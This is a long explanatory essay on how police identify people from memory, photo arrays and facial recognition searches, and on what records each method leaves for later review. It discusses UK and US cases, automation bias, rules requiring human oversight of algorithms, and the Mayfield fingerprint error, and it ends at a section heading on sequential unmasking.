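# Match scores, stored images and human judgement in police identification

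## How police identify people and what record each method leaves

Police identification means establishing who a person is, usually by linking a face seen at or near a crime to a name. Officers and witnesses have long done this from memory or by comparing a photograph with a face. Many forces now also use face recognition software, which compares an image of a face with a large store of others and returns the ones it scores as most alike. British police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database alone, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

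Every method of identification relies at some point on a person judging that someone is the man the police want. A supervisor, a defence lawyer or the man himself may later want to check how the officer or witness reached that judgement. What they can check depends on what the officer or witness had to look at and how much of it still exists a year later. Software adds a stored image, a score and a log. A second person can use the image to repeat the comparison, and the score may inform that comparison or bias it. The log is useful for showing who searched and when, but it gives little evidence of whether the face is the right one.

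### Memory and face matching

Recognition from memory means deciding that a face belongs to someone seen before. Face matching means deciding whether two faces in view belong to the same person, without having to remember either. The difference matters to a reviewer because both faces in a match can be kept on file, whereas recognition from memory relies on at least one face that is only remembered.

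When an officer watches shop footage and says "that's Daniel, I arrested him in March", the footage survives, but nobody can inspect the officer's memory of Daniel's face. In England and Wales, Code D of the Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE)* (2023), the code of practice on identification, has a separate procedure for testing this kind of claim, whether it comes from an officer or anyone else. A reviewer can ask how well the officer knew Daniel and whether a colleague had already suggested the name. It is much harder to find out what about the face prompted the name, and the officer may not know.

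An eyewitness may have seen a stranger only once, for a few seconds, with no camera running. Police commonly test such a witness with a photo array, which contains one photograph of the suspect and others of people known to be innocent. English police now usually use moving images. Nobody can store the memory itself, so the rules govern how police record and test it. Under Code D, police must write down the witness's first description before any identification procedure and give a copy to the suspect or the suspect's solicitor where practicable. An officer of at least inspector rank, from outside the investigation, is responsible for the procedure. If police take a witness around a neighbourhood to look for the offender, the accompanying officer should note the distance, the light, the weather, anything the witness says, and whether anyone drew the witness's attention to a particular person.

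Such records are only as reliable as the person who writes them. *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a lawsuit by the civil liberties group ACLU of Florida, describes the arrest of Robert Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. It alleges that an officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs one at a time and then all six together, while the warrant application called the procedure "sequential". If so, a judge reading the application could not have known that the manager also saw the photographs together. These are a plaintiff's allegations, not a court's findings, but the problem they describe is an ordinary one.

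The same case contains a face match made by eye. Dillon recalls the investigator telling him by telephone that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the surveillance footage, and was "convinced it was you". Because both images exist, anyone can put the mugshot beside the footage and look for the scar that Dillon says runs from his hairline to his nose. This makes the match easier to check than one made from memory, but comparing the images can still be difficult. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that even good photographs of one person can be hard to match after a change of hairstyle. The images also don't show how long the officer looked, which features he relied on, or what he already believed about Dillon, so that information is lost unless somebody writes it down at the time.

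### A retrospective search, step by step

A retrospective search starts from an image recorded earlier, such as a still from a shop camera, and looks for the same face in a gallery, the stored set of known faces. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* sets out the sequence for London in nine stages, which come down to these:

1. Staff load the gallery, mostly custody photographs, into the software. The software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that stands for its features.
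2. An officer or member of staff completes a form giving the purpose of the search and confirming that less intrusive methods have failed or would not work. A trained user uploads the probe image, the picture of the unknown person.
3. The software finds the faces in the picture, the user selects the right one, and the software makes a template of it.
4. The software compares that template with those in the gallery and gives each pair a match score, a number for how alike it finds the two faces.
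5. It returns a candidate list, ranked by score.
6. The user compares the candidates with the probe image and decides whether any is a "viable match".
7. If one is, the user sends a report to the investigating officer, who looks for other evidence and decides what to do.

The length of the list depends on two settings, according to the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute. One is the number of top matches to return, and the other is a threshold, the score a face must reach to appear on the list. If the threshold is low, the software will return the closest lookalikes even when the wanted person is not in the gallery. A list of twenty different people includes at least nineteen who are not the wanted person.

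According to the Federation of American Scientists, developers train a neural network on pairs of photographs, adjusting its internal numbers so that two images of the same person score higher and images of different people score lower. Nobody writes rules about features such as noses or ears, so the user gets a score without any reasons for it. The score is not the probability that the two images show the same person, although vendors and police sometimes call it a "confidence score".

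A facial recognition search can, in principle, leave the fullest record of the five routes. A force could keep the probe image, the whole candidate list with scores and ranks, the threshold, the software version, the user's name, the time and the user's reasons. The Metropolitan Police require much of this. Their system writes its audit log to a read-only database, so nobody can alter an entry afterwards. For each viable match, the user must explain why the two images seem to show the same person, naming features such as the hairline or the shape of an ear, which is more detail than officers usually give when they recognise someone from memory. The user must also confirm that they considered image quality, lighting and the time between the photographs.

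The match report is not required to include the score, the rank or any comparison with the next-best matches. It carries a standard warning that it is intelligence, not an expert facial comparison, and that the identifying officer will not supply a witness statement. Specialists can make a separate comparison for use as evidence after charge, but the court then hears from them and may never hear from the person who first picked the face.

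Even when a search leaves a record, the investigator may not receive all of it. In the Dillon case, a sergeant in another agency ran the search and, according to the investigator's notes, reported "a 93% match on facial features". The ACLU of Florida alleges that the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates or their scores, or warn that the probe image, apparently a photograph of a computer screen, was poor. Only a name and a percentage reached the warrant application. Investigators can also miss warnings about how to treat a result. British police inspectors found that some did not know facial recognition results were intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

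A reviewer needs the original output to check the original decision, because searching with the same probe image a year later may produce a different score and a different list. The gallery changes as police add and delete people. The force may also change its algorithm, and because each algorithm has its own kind of template, it must then make new templates from the original photographs.

### A live alert, step by step

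Live facial recognition compares passing faces with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how it works in London. A camera films people in a public place, and software converts each face into numerical values and compares them with the values for the faces on the watchlist. If a pair's score reaches a pre-set threshold, the software raises an alert and officers examine the two images. Otherwise, it deletes the passer-by's biometric data at once.

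Live facial recognition alerts an officer when a face clears the threshold, rather than producing a ranked list. The officer must judge one pair of images while the person is still nearby, but can also approach and question the person, which no user of a custody gallery can do. Under the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), officers must first consider whether the person's appearance, the system or the surroundings may have affected the alert, and an alert alone cannot justify an arrest, search or detention.

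A wrong match can still cause a person a good deal of trouble even when officers doubt it. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after facial recognition software matched him with his brother. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted he was the man on the watchlist, yet questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

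The British Transport Police require the operator to log every alert, and the decision whether to approach someone is recorded in the software. A central register holds the numbers of true and false alerts for each deployment. The biometric data behind an alert is normally deleted within 24 hours and the camera footage within 31 days. If the software misses a wanted person, there is no alert or log entry, and the only record is the footage.

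(A newer variant, operator-initiated facial recognition, has an officer photograph the person they are dealing with and search that picture on the spot. The Metropolitan Police have announced a six-month trial. The record it could leave is much like that of a retrospective search, with a better probe image.)

| Route | What a reviewer could have | What usually leaves no record |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's recognition from memory | Footage, if any; the officer's name; how the officer knows the person | The remembered face; what prompted the name |
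| Witness's choice from a photo array | First description; the photographs shown; the witness's words | What the witness originally saw |
| Face matching by eye | Both images; the officer's name; written reasons | Time spent looking; what the officer already believed |
| Retrospective search | Probe image; candidates, scores and ranks; threshold; user; time; reasons | How far the score or rank swayed the user |
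| Live alert | Camera frame; watchlist image; score; time; the officer's decision | Why the officer trusted or doubted the alert; wanted people missed |

### Accuracy, reviewability and accountability

A record of an identification does not show that it is accurate or that anyone is accountable for it, though these are easily confused. An identification is accurate if it is right. It is reviewable to the degree that someone else can later check how the police made it and whether it was right. Accountability means that a specific person or body has a duty to explain the decision and bear consequences for it.

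Suppose a search file holds a probe image, a custody photograph and a high match score, saved under a login that six people share. A defence lawyer compares the images and sees that the ears are plainly different. The stored images made it easy to review the identification and find that it was wrong, but the login doesn't show which of the six people made it, so none of them has to explain it.

Automation bias can affect how reliable the record is. It means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that it replaces one's own checking. For example, an officer shows automation bias by reading "93%" next to a face and no longer comparing the faces.

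Contextual bias occurs when facts irrelevant to a comparison, such as a candidate's criminal record, influence it. An officer who learns that a candidate has two burglary convictions may start to think the jawlines look more alike.

The log entry for a user who studied the faces carefully looks much like the entry for one who clicked on the top candidate, though timestamps might help distinguish them.

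### Three views of the record

One view is that stored images and scores make identification reviewable, because anyone with access can re-examine a search, which isn't possible with an officer's memory. On this view, the software suggests matches and people decide whether to accept them. This is also the official British position. *Police use of facial recognition* states that officers and trained operators "will always make the decisions" about suggested matches.

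Critics such as the ACLU of Florida argue that a precise-looking match score gives a false air of scientific certainty, and that officers then substitute it for the judgement it is supposed to inform. If so, the file contains a score and an officer's name, but no independent judgement for anyone to review.

The third view is that scores can help, but only if the officer first compares the faces without the score or the candidate's history and writes down a conclusion. The officer then sees the score and records any change of mind as such.

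People on all sides could agree that keeping the two images is better than losing them. They disagree about whether an officer who has seen the score can still judge the faces independently, whether reasons written afterwards describe that judgement or merely defend the score, and whether busy forces would follow a fixed order of work. Even an officer who does everything in the right order could identify the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on hard cases, so people may be unable to correct its errors.

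## The view that stored images and scores make identification reviewable

Supporters of facial recognition in the police and government mostly talk about catching offenders. When critics raise wrongful arrests, supporters reply that a person always checks the result. *Police use of facial recognition* states that police "never rely solely on a machine". In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, says he expects live facial recognition cameras to make people safer, provided an officer makes the final decision and there are proper legal safeguards and independent oversight.

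But an officer can check a match with great care and still leave nothing for anyone else to check. A better argument for the software concerns what survives the officer's decision. It runs like this:

1. People misidentify faces honestly, and honest mistakes are hard to spot. The Crown Prosecution Service, or CPS, warns that a witness who is honest but wrong can be compelling.
2. Nobody can look inside a witness's memory, or hand it to a second person to try.
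3. Anyone with access can show a stored image to a fresh examiner, who need not know what the first one decided.
4. If the police keep the gallery and software as they were, a technician can rerun the search and see whether the same faces come back in the same order.
5. A log shows who ran the search, who accepted the match and when, so a reviewer knows whom to question.

Most of the argument depends on the third step, and English judges have accepted something close to it. In *R v Lariba* (2015), some police officers recognised a man in security camera footage, but others who knew him did not, and the defence could put that to the jury. Nobody could test an eyewitness's memory this way. The judges observed that jurors "can see exactly what the witness saw and the image is permanent", a passage the Court of Appeal repeated in *Yaryare & Ors v R* (2020). The judges in *Lariba* were also concerned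 that jurors might simply trust a convincing officer, because the footage was too poor for them to identify the man themselves.

### Manson v. Brathwaite: no picture of the seller

The US Supreme Court's *Manson, Correction Commissioner v. Brathwaite* (1977) illustrates how little a court can check when the only record of an offender's face is an officer's memory. On 5 May 1970 Jimmy Glover, an undercover Connecticut state trooper, went to an apartment building in Hartford to buy heroin. He knocked, the door opened 12 to 18 inches, and he stood within two feet of the seller, whom he did not know, for two or three minutes. Minutes later he described the man to a colleague, D'Onofrio, as about five feet eleven, dark-skinned and heavily built, with a short Afro and high cheekbones. D'Onofrio thought this might be Brathwaite, a man he knew by sight, and left a police photograph of him at Glover's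 office. Two days later Glover looked at the photograph while alone and identified Brathwaite as the seller.

Nobody showed Glover any other faces, and the prosecution never explained why. At the trial, eight months after the sale, Glover said he had "no doubt whatsoever". Brathwaite testified that he had been ill at home that day. The jury convicted him, and he received a sentence of six to nine years. A federal appeals court later held that the trial court should have excluded the photograph evidence, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice Blackmun wrote that a suggestive procedure does not rule out an identification that is reliable enough. He wrote that judges should consider how good a view the witness had, how closely they paid attention, how accurate their first description was, how certain they were and how much time had passed. Judges should then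 weigh this against the corrupting effect of the suggestion.

Most of that information came from Glover himself. The informant who went with him remembered a woman at the door, but admitted that he was using heroin daily and could not recall events well. Glover's description seems firmer, because he gave it before he saw the photograph. But Brathwaite's fit with it proves very little, because D'Onofrio chose him for that fit, and the appeals court thought the description could have applied to hundreds of Black men in Hartford. The jury had a photograph that everyone agreed showed Brathwaite, but no picture of the seller to compare it with. A camera in that hallway could have provided one.

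The Supreme Court conceded that D'Onofrio would have done better to show Glover an array of similar-looking people. An array would have tested Glover's memory but could not have preserved it. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that Brathwaite "may well be innocent", but nobody can settle the case now by looking at the evidence again. Marshall recalled that ten years earlier the Court had drawn on studies by scholars such as John Wigmore and Felix Frankfurter to warn how often witnesses identify the wrong person.

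### R v Smith and Part B of Code D

Footage preserves the image an officer relied on, but it does not explain the officer's decision. In *R v Smith* (2008), officers who had not witnessed a crime watched security camera footage of it and said they recognised suspects. One officer relied on build and clothing, without the face: "it's everything, it's not one particular thing, it's the whole really".

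An eyewitness can describe the offender before seeing any suspect, which lets a reviewer compare the description with the eventual choice. An officer watching footage can hardly describe a suspect from memory before picking him out. As quoted in Yaryare, the judges in Smith feared that an officer might "merely assert" recognition, with no objective means of testing it. They held that, even where the footage survives, police must record the officer's first reactions, including:

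- any failure to recognise the person on a first viewing;
- any failure to pick out anyone else;
- the words the officer used, and any doubts;
- whatever in the image triggered the recognition.

The convictions for murder and attempted murder stood because there was other evidence. *R v Dean Martin Smith & 5 Ors* (2008), a case summary from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, gives the outcome.

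Part B of the code of practice, the Home Office's *PACE Code D 2017 (accessible)* (2017), now sets out the procedure for such viewings. At these arranged viewings, police ask someone who did not witness the crime, often a colleague, whether they recognise anyone they know. Viewers normally watch separately and cannot talk to others who have seen or will see the material. Nobody may hint at an identity, remind them of a photograph or tell them whether a previous viewer recognised anyone. The organiser must warn them that someone they know may or may not appear, and should normally let them watch everything twice before asking for a decision.

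Police must then record what the viewer already knew about any suspect, what anyone told them beforehand, and who arranged and controlled the viewing. If the viewer recognises someone, the record must include the reason, the words used, any doubts and the features that prompted the recognition. The viewer must check the record, and the guidance notes stress that police should make it as soon as practicable, while the viewing is fresh in the mind. When an officer comes across the picture in a bulletin or on social media, Part C applies, and police must reconstruct the same details afterwards as far as they can.

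Part B does not fit a facial recognition search very well, because it tests whether viewers recognise somebody they know, while a search user usually compares images of strangers. It would matter later if an investigator asked a neighbourhood officer to view the footage and confirm the match. Sending the candidate's name and custody photograph with the footage would give the officer the kind of hint that Part B forbids.

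### When the image survives but the note does not

Judges have been fairly forgiving about missing notes. They tend to uphold convictions where the images are good and the officer can explain the recognition later. However, they quashed the conviction in *R v JD* (2012), where a colleague had told the officer whom she expected him to see, and he then said he had no doubt without naming a single feature.

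The Yaryare case arose from a series of fights in Leicester in 2015 that ended with a stabbing. Detective Constable Emma Bee investigated for nearly three years and watched the footage hundreds of times. Two colleagues had suggested Yaryare's name to her before she watched it. Police had at first identified another man in the footage as somebody else, and without a proper log nobody could trace how the name had changed. Three days after the trial began, Bee gave her fullest account of the features she had relied on. The trial judge thought the defence was asking for a "counsel of perfection". The Court of Appeal accepted that nobody can note every passing thought, but held that Bee should have recorded when she first saw a likeness, which features struck her and anything that counted against the identification. It still upheld the convictions, because the jury had the same clear footage and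 could test her reasons against it.

The Court of Appeal went further in *R v William Bogie* (2023), upholding convictions despite breaches of Code D that it called "multiple and significant". A masked man had robbed a newspaper delivery driver of his van at knifepoint, and two detectives recognised Bogie in petrol station footage recorded four hours before the robbery. The first, DC Arthur, had seen Bogie in person only from behind and otherwise knew him from photographs. He gave Bogie's name to the second detective, who had not yet watched the footage, and made no statement about his own recognition for five months. The court upheld the convictions because the officers eventually explained themselves and jurors could compare the footage with custody photographs and with Bogie in the dock.

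These rulings support the idea that a surviving image can make up for a poor note, but the judges may have trusted the comparison too much. Jurors who have just heard two detectives name the man are hardly independent examiners, and strangers' faces are difficult to match even in good photographs. The appeal judges were also deciding whether the convictions were safe, which does not establish that the detectives had the right man.

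A note written promptly also does not guarantee a useful explanation. In *R v Chaney* (2009), the judges pointed out that people may find it hard to say which features allow them to recognise someone. An officer who has to fill in a box on a form will probably name a feature, such as the hairline, whether or not it led to the recognition. The note is still worth having because a reviewer can check whether the hairlines match.

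### What a score adds

Nothing in Part B requires a match score. A reviewer who has the original image and a candid note, written promptly, can already compare the faces and question the officer's reasoning without software.

A match score adds little to a review of the officer's own judgement. When DC Arthur put himself at 90 to 95 per cent certain, he was telling the jury how sure he felt. A match score comes from the two images rather than from anyone's confidence, but it comes without reasons that a lawyer could challenge. Rerunning an unchanged search should produce the same score. That helps to confirm that the log is genuine, but it doesn't independently check the match, because the software will repeat any mistake.

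The case for keeping search results is stronger when the question is how the police came to suspect a person. In Manson, D'Onofrio went from a description to a single photograph, and nobody can tell whether he considered other men first. A saved candidate list would show which other faces the software returned, and the scores would show whether the top candidate ranked far above the next one or only slightly above it. These records could help a defendant like Bogie, whose lawyers argued that another man matched the figure at the petrol station.

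Testers can also run software on thousands of known faces, but nobody has tested DC Arthur this way. *Police use of facial recognition* reports that the National Physical Laboratory found that searches of the Police National Database returned the right person 99% of the time when that person was in the database. The laboratory also found that in some circumstances the software was more likely to return wrong candidates from certain demographic groups. A reviewer can use such results to judge how far to trust the system in general, but not to establish whether the man in a particular file is the right one. The 99% figure also doesn't apply if the offender was never in the database.

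A more modest reason to keep the score is that it may have influenced the officer. Under Part B, police record anything the viewer heard beforehand because a hint can influence recognition, and a high score seen before comparing the faces is also a hint. If the file omits the score, a reviewer will think the officer's opinion was more independent than it was.

### What the argument requires

Images and logs make an identification reviewable only if police keep them and let someone else see them. Police need to keep the original image as received, as well as any cropped or brightened copy they searched with. In Bogie's case, the only moving footage of the man without his Covid mask disappeared before the trial, leaving some stills of poorer quality. The detectives remembered the man laughing but had not noticed a missing tooth, and Bogie had a tooth missing. If the footage had survived, anyone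 could have checked it for the missing tooth.

The user must also record the decision when they make it, under their own name, including any doubts and rejected candidates. The reasoning in Smith about failed recognitions applies equally to failed searches. Suppose an officer searches with nine different stills and accepts no candidate, then accepts one from a search with a tenth. A file containing only the tenth search would make the match look much stronger than it is.

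Police have to save the full candidate list when they run the search, with the scores, ranks, threshold and software version, since a later search may not reproduce it. If they keep only the chosen face, a reviewer can check that one comparison but can't tell how many similar-looking people the user passed over.

Somebody independent of the investigation must be able to examine the stored images and scores, ideally before a suspect has spent months on bail or pleaded guilty. The Home Office's planned watchdog would oversee how forces use the technology, but a defendant needs someone to examine the match in their own case. Yaryare's lawyers could have the footage examined because the prosecution had exhibited what it relied on and disclosed the rest. The prosecution's analyst had found "strong support" for the view that Yaryare was the man on camera. The defence hired its own analyst, who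 found only "some support", and the jury heard both.

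## The view that a match score displaces the officer's own judgement

Critics of facial recognition argue that a match score makes the officer who sees it less likely to disagree with the match, and then makes whoever checks the officer's work less likely to disagree as well. A second opinion is useful only if the person giving it might disagree, as the defence's analyst partly did in Yaryare's case.

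Many campaigners want more than this argument could justify. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) gives the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, which wants a ban whether or not the software is accurate. Better records wouldn't resolve that objection, but they might resolve the complaint about displaced judgement, because most of its premises are claims about how people behave, which researchers can test.

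| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The file holds the software's output but not the officer's reasons. | Empirical; it varies from force to force |
| An officer who has seen a score cannot compare the faces as if the score were unknown. | Empirical; the size of the effect matters most |
| If the score swayed the officer, the officer's agreement is not independent evidence for the match. | Logical; it follows from what "independent" means |
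| Supervisors and judges see the same score, or evidence that grew out of it. | Empirical; it depends on procedure |
| The score sways them as it swayed the officer. | Empirical |

The critics conclude that review will tend to fail in the same cases as the original decision.

### What the officer adds to the file

In much of the United States, the case file contains little about the officer's reasoning. Garvie (2023), in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology*, reports that most jurisdictions do not require officers to record how they concluded that two faces belong to the same person, and that most do not require training in the task.

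In London, at least on paper, a match score does not displace the officer's own judgement, because the Metropolitan Police require users to name the features that match. Critics can still doubt the value of those reasons. The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog, warns in *Facial Recognition Surveillance Doesn't Necessarily Make You Safer* that investigators may work backwards from the result of a tool that seems authoritative. The software picks candidates because they resemble the probe image, so an officer who has already settled on the top candidate can easily find similar features. Differences are more informative, but that officer has little reason to look for them.

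Some sociologists think the influence starts before any comparison. Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, studied live facial recognition trials in London and South Wales. An officer who recognises a wanted man in the street forms his own suspicion. With an alert, they argue, officers act more like "intermediaries", interpreting a suggestion that reached them before they had any suspicion. But they also found that officers' discretion shaped how the technology worked in practice, and they prefer the term "assisted" to "automated" recognition. Their study supports the claim that alerts influence officers' judgement, which is weaker than the claim that alerts displace it.

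Fussey, the legal scholar Daragh Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens later raised the stronger concern with a House of Lords committee. According to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, they wrote that if officers defer to the software, a decision that still counts as human-led could become automated in practice.

### Complacency and automation bias

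The psychological research behind these worries predates police facial recognition. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments, many in aviation, on people working with automated systems. They describe complacency and bias as overlapping problems.

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. It occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. A detective with fifteen open cases and a search tool that has been right all month is in roughly that position. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and practice alone does not eliminate it.

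Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of error when they use a machine's advice. In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice, as when an officer accepts the top candidate although the ears plainly differ. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, the right man may be eighth on the list with a middling score, and the officer never studies his face. Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, cite evidence of both errors among people using fingerprint search systems, who wrongly accept prints near the top of the list and miss true matches lower down.

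Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems largely by attention. People may look at the contrary evidence but give it too little attention to take it in, without consciously trusting the machine or deciding to stop thinking. This matters for review because, even after such a lapse, an officer could truthfully testify to having compared the two faces. Timestamps would not reveal the lapse either, since they record only how long a picture was open.

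Their review also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If that holds for faces, the standard warning that a match is only a lead will do little. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that such warnings have failed, and points to wrongful arrests by forces that had them. He concedes that nobody knows why they failed. The cause could be deference to computers, but it could also be poor training, pressure to close cases or the lack of consequences for officers. The arrests are therefore consistent with automation bias but do not confirm it. They also cannot show how often a warning worked, because the news does not report arrests that officers decided against making.

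### How a second check repeats the first mistake

An invented example shows what critics mean by independent evidence. Suppose an officer compares 100 pairs of photographs in which both show the same person and 100 pairs that show two lookalikes. Without scores, she accepts 80 of the true pairs and 30 of the lookalikes. Her "yes" is useful because she is nearly three times as likely to give it to a true pair. Now suppose every pair comes with a high score, and she accepts 95 of the true pairs and 85 of the lookalikes. Her "yes" now adds almost no information for anyone who already knows the score. She may also be more confident, which could make her a more persuasive witness.

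Suppose a supervisor of equal skill then checks her work. If neither sees a score and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about 9 of the 100 lookalikes. If both see the high scores and each accepts 85, they must agree on at least 70 wrong matches. Each of those 70 files would show that two officers approved the match. Parasuraman and Manzey give some reason to expect this, since they found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals.

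An officer's mistakes are rarely independent of the software's, even when the officer sees no score. Garvie points out that many algorithms give higher scores to a wrong candidate who shares the wanted person's race, sex and age. People also tend to confuse such faces. A human check works best when the person and the software make different mistakes, and here their mistakes partly overlap.

A judge who is asked for a warrant may be in a worse position than the supervisor, because the judge has no faces to compare and cannot account for facts left out of the application. The ACLU of Florida alleges that the application in Robert Dillon's case left out a search of number plate readers that had found no trace of his car near the restaurant.

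The error can also mislead a judge who never hears of the score. Police often follow a search by putting the candidate in a photo array. Unlike the other people in the array, he was selected by software for his likeness to the offender. Even if he is innocent, he is likely to be the best likeness there, and Wessler argues that the witness will often pick him. Detroit's chief of police has acknowledged that this can taint an array. The warrant application can then cite an eyewitness, which sounds like separate confirmation, and Garvie notes that some applications never mention the search. This part of the critics' case is especially strong because it doesn't depend on officers or witnesses deferring to the score.

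### Green on rules that require human oversight

Governments usually respond to such concerns by requiring a person to make the decision. Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that, by promising a check, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools without fixing them.

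One of Green's examples is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. The court relied on judges to use their own discretion and to heed written warnings about the estimate's limits. Another example comes from Detroit, where the police chief and software vendors blamed detectives after a false match led to a wrongful arrest. In Green's account, officials justify trusting a tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and justify continuing to trust it after an error by blaming that person.

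Time is a further problem. Green says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that the people overseeing algorithms such as Google's spam protection have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A user working through a long candidate list might face the same pressure.

Green wants to move the burden from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. For facial recognition, the agency would have to test officers together with the software on faces whose identities the testers know, and could not offer a policy stating that an officer always decides as evidence.

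His second objection, that oversight rules legitimise bad tools, is harder to test than his first, because testing it requires knowing what governments would have done without the rules. They might have dropped the software or used it with no human check. Even a poor check stops some errors, so a police force could reasonably keep the rule while giving up the claim that it makes the software safe.

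### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the phrase for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's metaphor the human protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

She begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press at first blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

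Her aircraft example is closer to police work. American regulations make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators certify the autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a confused handover causes a crash, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be found to have failed.

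Police searches divide responsibility in a similar way. The software is meant to return the faces most like the probe image. If it returns an innocent lookalike, it has still worked as intended, and the officer who accepted the match is responsible for the mistake. That may be fair if the officer saw the full list and had time to study it, but it is less fair to an investigator who received only one name and "93%" from another agency and did not know how many other people had scored 92%.

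Elish does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. She also writes about whom people blame and leaves legal liability aside. Her idea should not become an excuse, because the pilots in her main example had a few minutes to save their aircraft, while a detective usually has days to check where a suspect was.

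### Replies to the critics

Officers took hints from one another long before they had match scores, as detectives did in the Yaryare and Bogie cases. Such hints often go unrecorded, while a force can log a score automatically. There is also some evidence that people defer to machines no more than to other people. When Pearson and colleagues asked volunteers to tell real faces from synthetic ones, the volunteers followed advice about as often when they thought it came from people as when they thought it came from AI.

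This reply shows that a score is one hint among many, and that a logged hint is more useful to a reviewer than a forgotten one, but not that the officer's agreement is independent. Pearson and colleagues also suggest why a machine's advice may be harder to weigh than a colleague's. People hesitate and rephrase when they are unsure, and listeners use those signs to judge how much to trust them. A colleague might say "it could be Yaryare, I suppose", whereas software displays every score in the same format, without any such signs of doubt.

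Defenders can also answer the argument about review by proposing that the reviewer see the two images but not the score. This removes one source of shared error, and it is possible only because the images were kept. Other sources remain, because the reviewer will probably guess that somebody has already picked this face, and the face is still a lookalike chosen by software. According to Forensic Resources, an American resource for defence lawyers, Clare Garvie's longer study of the subject suggests that faces themselves carry biasing information, so there may be no procedure that removes the risk altogether. Still, a reviewer who has seen only the images is better placed than one who has also seen the score. The critics' conclusion holds for review as many forces would carry it out, but much less for a review designed to avoid the problem.

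Green himself notes that people sometimes override good advice from machines as well as accepting bad advice. An officer who dismisses a correct match may leave an offender free, and one who ignores a low score may arrest a man the software rated a poor likeness. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson doubted the alert, so it had not displaced their judgement of his face, but their doubts made little difference to how they treated him.

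Computer Weekly reports that Fussey, Murray and Stevens wanted police to monitor how often, and in what circumstances, officers reject the software's suggestions. The figures would be useful, but a 95% acceptance rate could result from excellent software or inattentive officers. To tell which, someone would have to secretly add wrong candidates to the suggestions and count how many the officers accept.

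## The view that scores help only under a strict order of work

Many forensic psychologists want secret tests of this kind to be a routine part of searching. They agree that match scores can mislead people, but they think the danger depends mostly on when the officer sees the score and what the officer has already written down. If the officer records an answer before seeing the score, the score cannot have influenced that answer.

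Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, found that randomly assigned scores changed how alike two faces looked to volunteers. They want police to adopt an order of work that psychologists developed for other kinds of forensic evidence after errors such as the FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield. They do not conclude that police should give up the software.

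### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, senior FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways bias could have entered. A computer search had picked out Mayfield's print as similar, and its rankings may have swayed the examiners. They studied his print alongside the one from the scene without first analysing each on its own. They knew he was on an FBI watch list. Those who verified the match knew what the original examiner had decided.

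All of this could happen in a face search. The side-by-side comparison is the least obvious problem because it seems like the natural way to do the job. Suppose a candidate has a scar on his left cheek and the probe image has a pale smear in the same place. An examiner who has already seen the candidate will probably take the smear for a scar, while one who had described the probe image first might have recorded it as glare.

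The US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that comparing the prints side by side had probably encouraged this kind of backwards reasoning. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory moved towards a more linear approach partly because of that finding.

### Sequential unmasking, step by step

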